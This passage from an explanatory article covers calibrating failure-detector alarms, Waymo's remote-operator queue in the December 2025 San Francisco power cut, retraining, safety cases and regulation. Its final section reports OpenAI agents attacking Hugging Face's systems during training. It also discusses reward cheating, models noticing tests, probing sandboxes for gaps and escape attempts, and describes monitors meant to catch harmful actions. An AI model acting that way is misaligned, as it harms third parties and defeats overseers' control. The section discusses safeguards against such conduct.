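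$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds the 95th smallest.

This works because the next successful run, if it comes from the same conditions as the 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the runs are ranked together. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5 per cent. With fewer than 19 runs, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of runs, so no threshold can be justified.

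The 5 per cent is an average over all sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have collected. About one set in twenty gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 9 per cent. An engineer who wants a promise about a particular threshold can use the 98th smallest score instead, which gives 96 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 5 per cent.

Using the highest score in each run matters because a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each of 50 independent checks would trigger at least one in 92 per cent of successful runs. But scores may rise naturally during a run, so a constant threshold can be too lax at the start and too strict at the end. SAFE's threshold therefore varies with time. To construct such a threshold, the engineer can compute the average score $\mu_t$ and its spread $\sigma_t$ at each moment from a separate set of successful runs. The engineer then finds the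 largest value of $(s_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$ in each of the 99 calibration runs, where $s_t$ is the score, and sets $c$ to the 95th smallest of these 99 values. The monitor raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds $\mu_t + c\,\sigma_t$, and the 5 per cent false-alarm rate again applies to the whole run.

### Missed failures and changed conditions

This calculation uses only successful runs, so it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch failures. A detector that outputs random numbers also meets the 5 per cent limit, but it catches only 5 per cent of failures.

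To limit missed failures, the engineer can calibrate the alarm on failed runs. With 99 failed runs, an alarm that sounds whenever a score is at or above the 5th smallest of their scores misses at most 5 per cent of similar failures on average. But this threshold doesn't limit false alarms, and a controller that fails once in a hundred runs needs about 9,900 runs to produce 99 failures.

When failures are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is good. Suppose the controller fails in 1 per cent of runs, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In 10,000 runs it raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is real. People who answer these alarms may stop taking them seriously.

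The ranking argument also fails under distribution shift, because the new run is no longer comparable with the 99. If a lamp breaks and the darker images raise every score, half of all successful runs may trigger an alarm. These false alarms are a nuisance, but they make the shift easy to notice. If 40 of 200 successful runs trigger an alarm when about 10 should, the conditions have almost certainly changed. A shift that doesn't affect the scores is more dangerous. For example, as a gripper wears smooth, the images and scores may stay the same while more and more cups slip.

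*SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered runs can make failure detection more reliable under distribution shift. These runs can prepare a detector for changes the engineers thought of, but the calibration gives no guarantee for other changes.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

An alarm is useful only if someone can respond to it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases they also send a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

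Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It said that at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and the operators fell behind, so some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

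The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of them. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, seems to confuse stops with cars when it describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, but its figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve fits Waymo's percentage.

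An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose 800 cars share 20 operators, who each answer two requests a minute. If each car asks once an hour, the operators receive about 13 requests a minute and can handle 40. If a power cut makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, they receive 80 a minute at first, and the queue grows until 400 cars are waiting, each for ten minutes.

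*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The city points out that its records were not designed to measure the effects of driverless cars, and that staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

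None of this contradicts Waymo's crash statistics, because they don't count blocked ambulances. Each car also did roughly what its designers intended by waiting when unsure. Waiting works well when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds need help at once. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some taxis were blocking each other, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent.

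Waymo called the situation "a novel challenge", and its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. But according to SFMTA, the hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as having no power, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Marking an area this way effectively raises the threshold for an alarm, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars cross dark junctions safely without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence, since operators confirmed some of them.

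The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. This is reasonable because queue length depends on the number of cars per operator. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to reveal that number at a city hearing in March 2026.

### What survives retraining

Waymo changed its software in response to the power cut, and most companies retrain their networks when they find a weakness. Retraining changes the weights, so evidence about the old network may not apply to the new one.

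| Evidence | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof about the network or the closed loop | Invalid until a verifier has checked the new weights |
| Lyapunov or barrier function for the closed loop | May still work, but a verifier must check it again |
| Bound on the success rate from trials | Invalid, except for runs that the new network would not have changed |
| Threshold of a failure detector | Needs new calibration runs |
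| Proof of a safety filter | Valid if the filter and its inputs don't depend on the network |

The last row is a strong practical argument for safety filters. But the proof no longer holds if the retrained network also supplies the filter's measurements, for example by detecting obstacles in camera images. The filter may also have to intervene more often after retraining, so engineers still need new trials to find out how well the car drives.

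Repeating a proof can take from seconds for the cruise controller to days for a drone. A proof with a margin can avoid some of this work. Suppose the original proof for the cruise controller allows every command to be off by up to 0.1 metres per second squared. It then also covers any new network whose commands stay within that margin of the old network's for every input the proof covers. A verifier can check this by treating the two networks as one and bounding the difference between their outputs.

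Engineers can reuse old trials in a similar way if the controller chooses from a short list of actions, such as "brake", "hold" and "accelerate". They feed the recorded inputs of each old run to the new network. If it chooses the same action at every step, the run would have gone the same way, so it counts as a trial of the new network. If it chooses differently at any step, the outcome is unknown, and the cautious choice is to count the run as a failure. With 300 successful old runs, two of which the new network would have changed, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 2.1 per cent. This bound is valid only if the retraining did not use these runs. The method is of little use for continuous commands, since two networks almost never output exactly the same number.

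### The safety case

No single proof or trial covers the controller, its sensors, its operators and its updates, so many industries use a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence.

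To use invented figures, the main claim for a car with a braking filter might be that it hits the car ahead in at most 0.2 per cent of braking encounters. A proof shows that the filter prevents a collision if the brakes and the radar work as assumed. Measurements show that the brakes are too weak in at most 0.01 per cent of encounters, and trials show that the radar misses the other car in at most 0.1 per cent. Adding these two figures gives an upper bound on collisions of 0.11 per cent, whether or not the two problems occur together. The chances that the measurements or trials gave a wrong bound also add up.

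This format shows which assumption each piece of evidence supports, but it can't show that the list of dangers is complete. A safety case that considered each Waymo car separately could have been correct at every step and still missed the queue for remote operators.

### What authorities accept

Conventional aviation standards require engineers to trace every line of software back to a requirement, which they can't do for a neural network because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that replaces this tracing with "learning assurance". Developers must define the operating conditions, show that their data cover them, and test the trained network on separate data. They must also provide numerical bounds on how much worse the network may do on new data. Proofs can support robustness claims,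 but the guidance does not require a proof of the network's whole behaviour.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, has been working since 2019 on a standard called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes it as a process standard. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while a EUROCAE list of planned documents gave the end of 2026.

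A process standard requires evidence that the developers worked carefully, not evidence of a low failure rate. Aviation already relies on this kind of evidence for conventional software, because nobody can run a test long enough to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The approach is less convincing for neural networks, because a careful team can still train a network with an unexpected weakness. Makers of small aircraft can partly avoid this problem by using conventional monitors to check the network under ASTM F3269.

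For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise even when the system works as designed, such as a camera system failing to recognise an overturned lorry. Developers have to find dangerous situations, reduce the risk from the known ones, and argue that few unknown ones remain. Their argument can include statistical targets, such as a number of kilometres without a dangerous event. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a full safety case, including measurements in service that would reveal a false assumption, but doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

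UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically. It requires the system to cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and authorities check this with an audit and driving tests. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, adds requirements for a safety case and for reporting incidents in service.

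Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum and doesn't require a confidence level, so a provider could declare 97 per cent accuracy based on tests that resemble the training data, and a buyer would have to ask about the test conditions. The article doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws.

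Under the AI Act, a system that keeps learning in service does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider described in advance and the original assessment covered. Other substantial changes require a new assessment.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

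| Text | Status | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Published 2024, not binding | Documented process, with statistical bounds |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft released for comment in 2025 | Documented process |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Reasoned argument, often with statistics |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Safety case |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force for automated lane keeping | Audit and driving tests |
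| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Drafted for adoption in 2026 | Safety case, audit, tests and reports from service |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Declared accuracy |

None of these texts demands a proof about the network itself, though a company that has one can include it in the argument.

### Safety cases for training AI models

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes safety cases for training itself, a stage that the standards above hardly address. During reinforcement learning, a language-model agent runs code and uses tools, so it can cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such reinforcement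 learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes evidence from tests, reviews and records. Developers should check the training tasks for ways to collect reward by cheating. They should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which training can't continue. They should also let partly trained models attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which they run, to find gaps. Records of the agents' actions should be impossible to alter, and a live monitor should catch nearly all harmful actions.

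That last requirement limits missed harmful actions, whereas the 5 per cent threshold above limits only false alarms. To show that a monitor catches nearly all harmful actions, developers need many examples of such actions, and the result holds only for similar ones. Training also changes the model's weights continually, so a measurement may not describe the model a few days later. Like a safety filter, the sandbox has the advantage that its design doesn't depend on the weights. But a more capable model may find a gap that an earlier one missed, so developers have to keep testing the sandbox with attacks throughout training.

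According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alarm within a set time. A paused training run is usually harmless, but a stopped car can block an ambulance, so this rule would have suited Waymo's hotline less well.

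The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He wants an attempt at a forbidden action to count as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. Counting attempts would also show sooner whether a model is getting worse, because attempts are more frequent than successful escapes.

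The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release.
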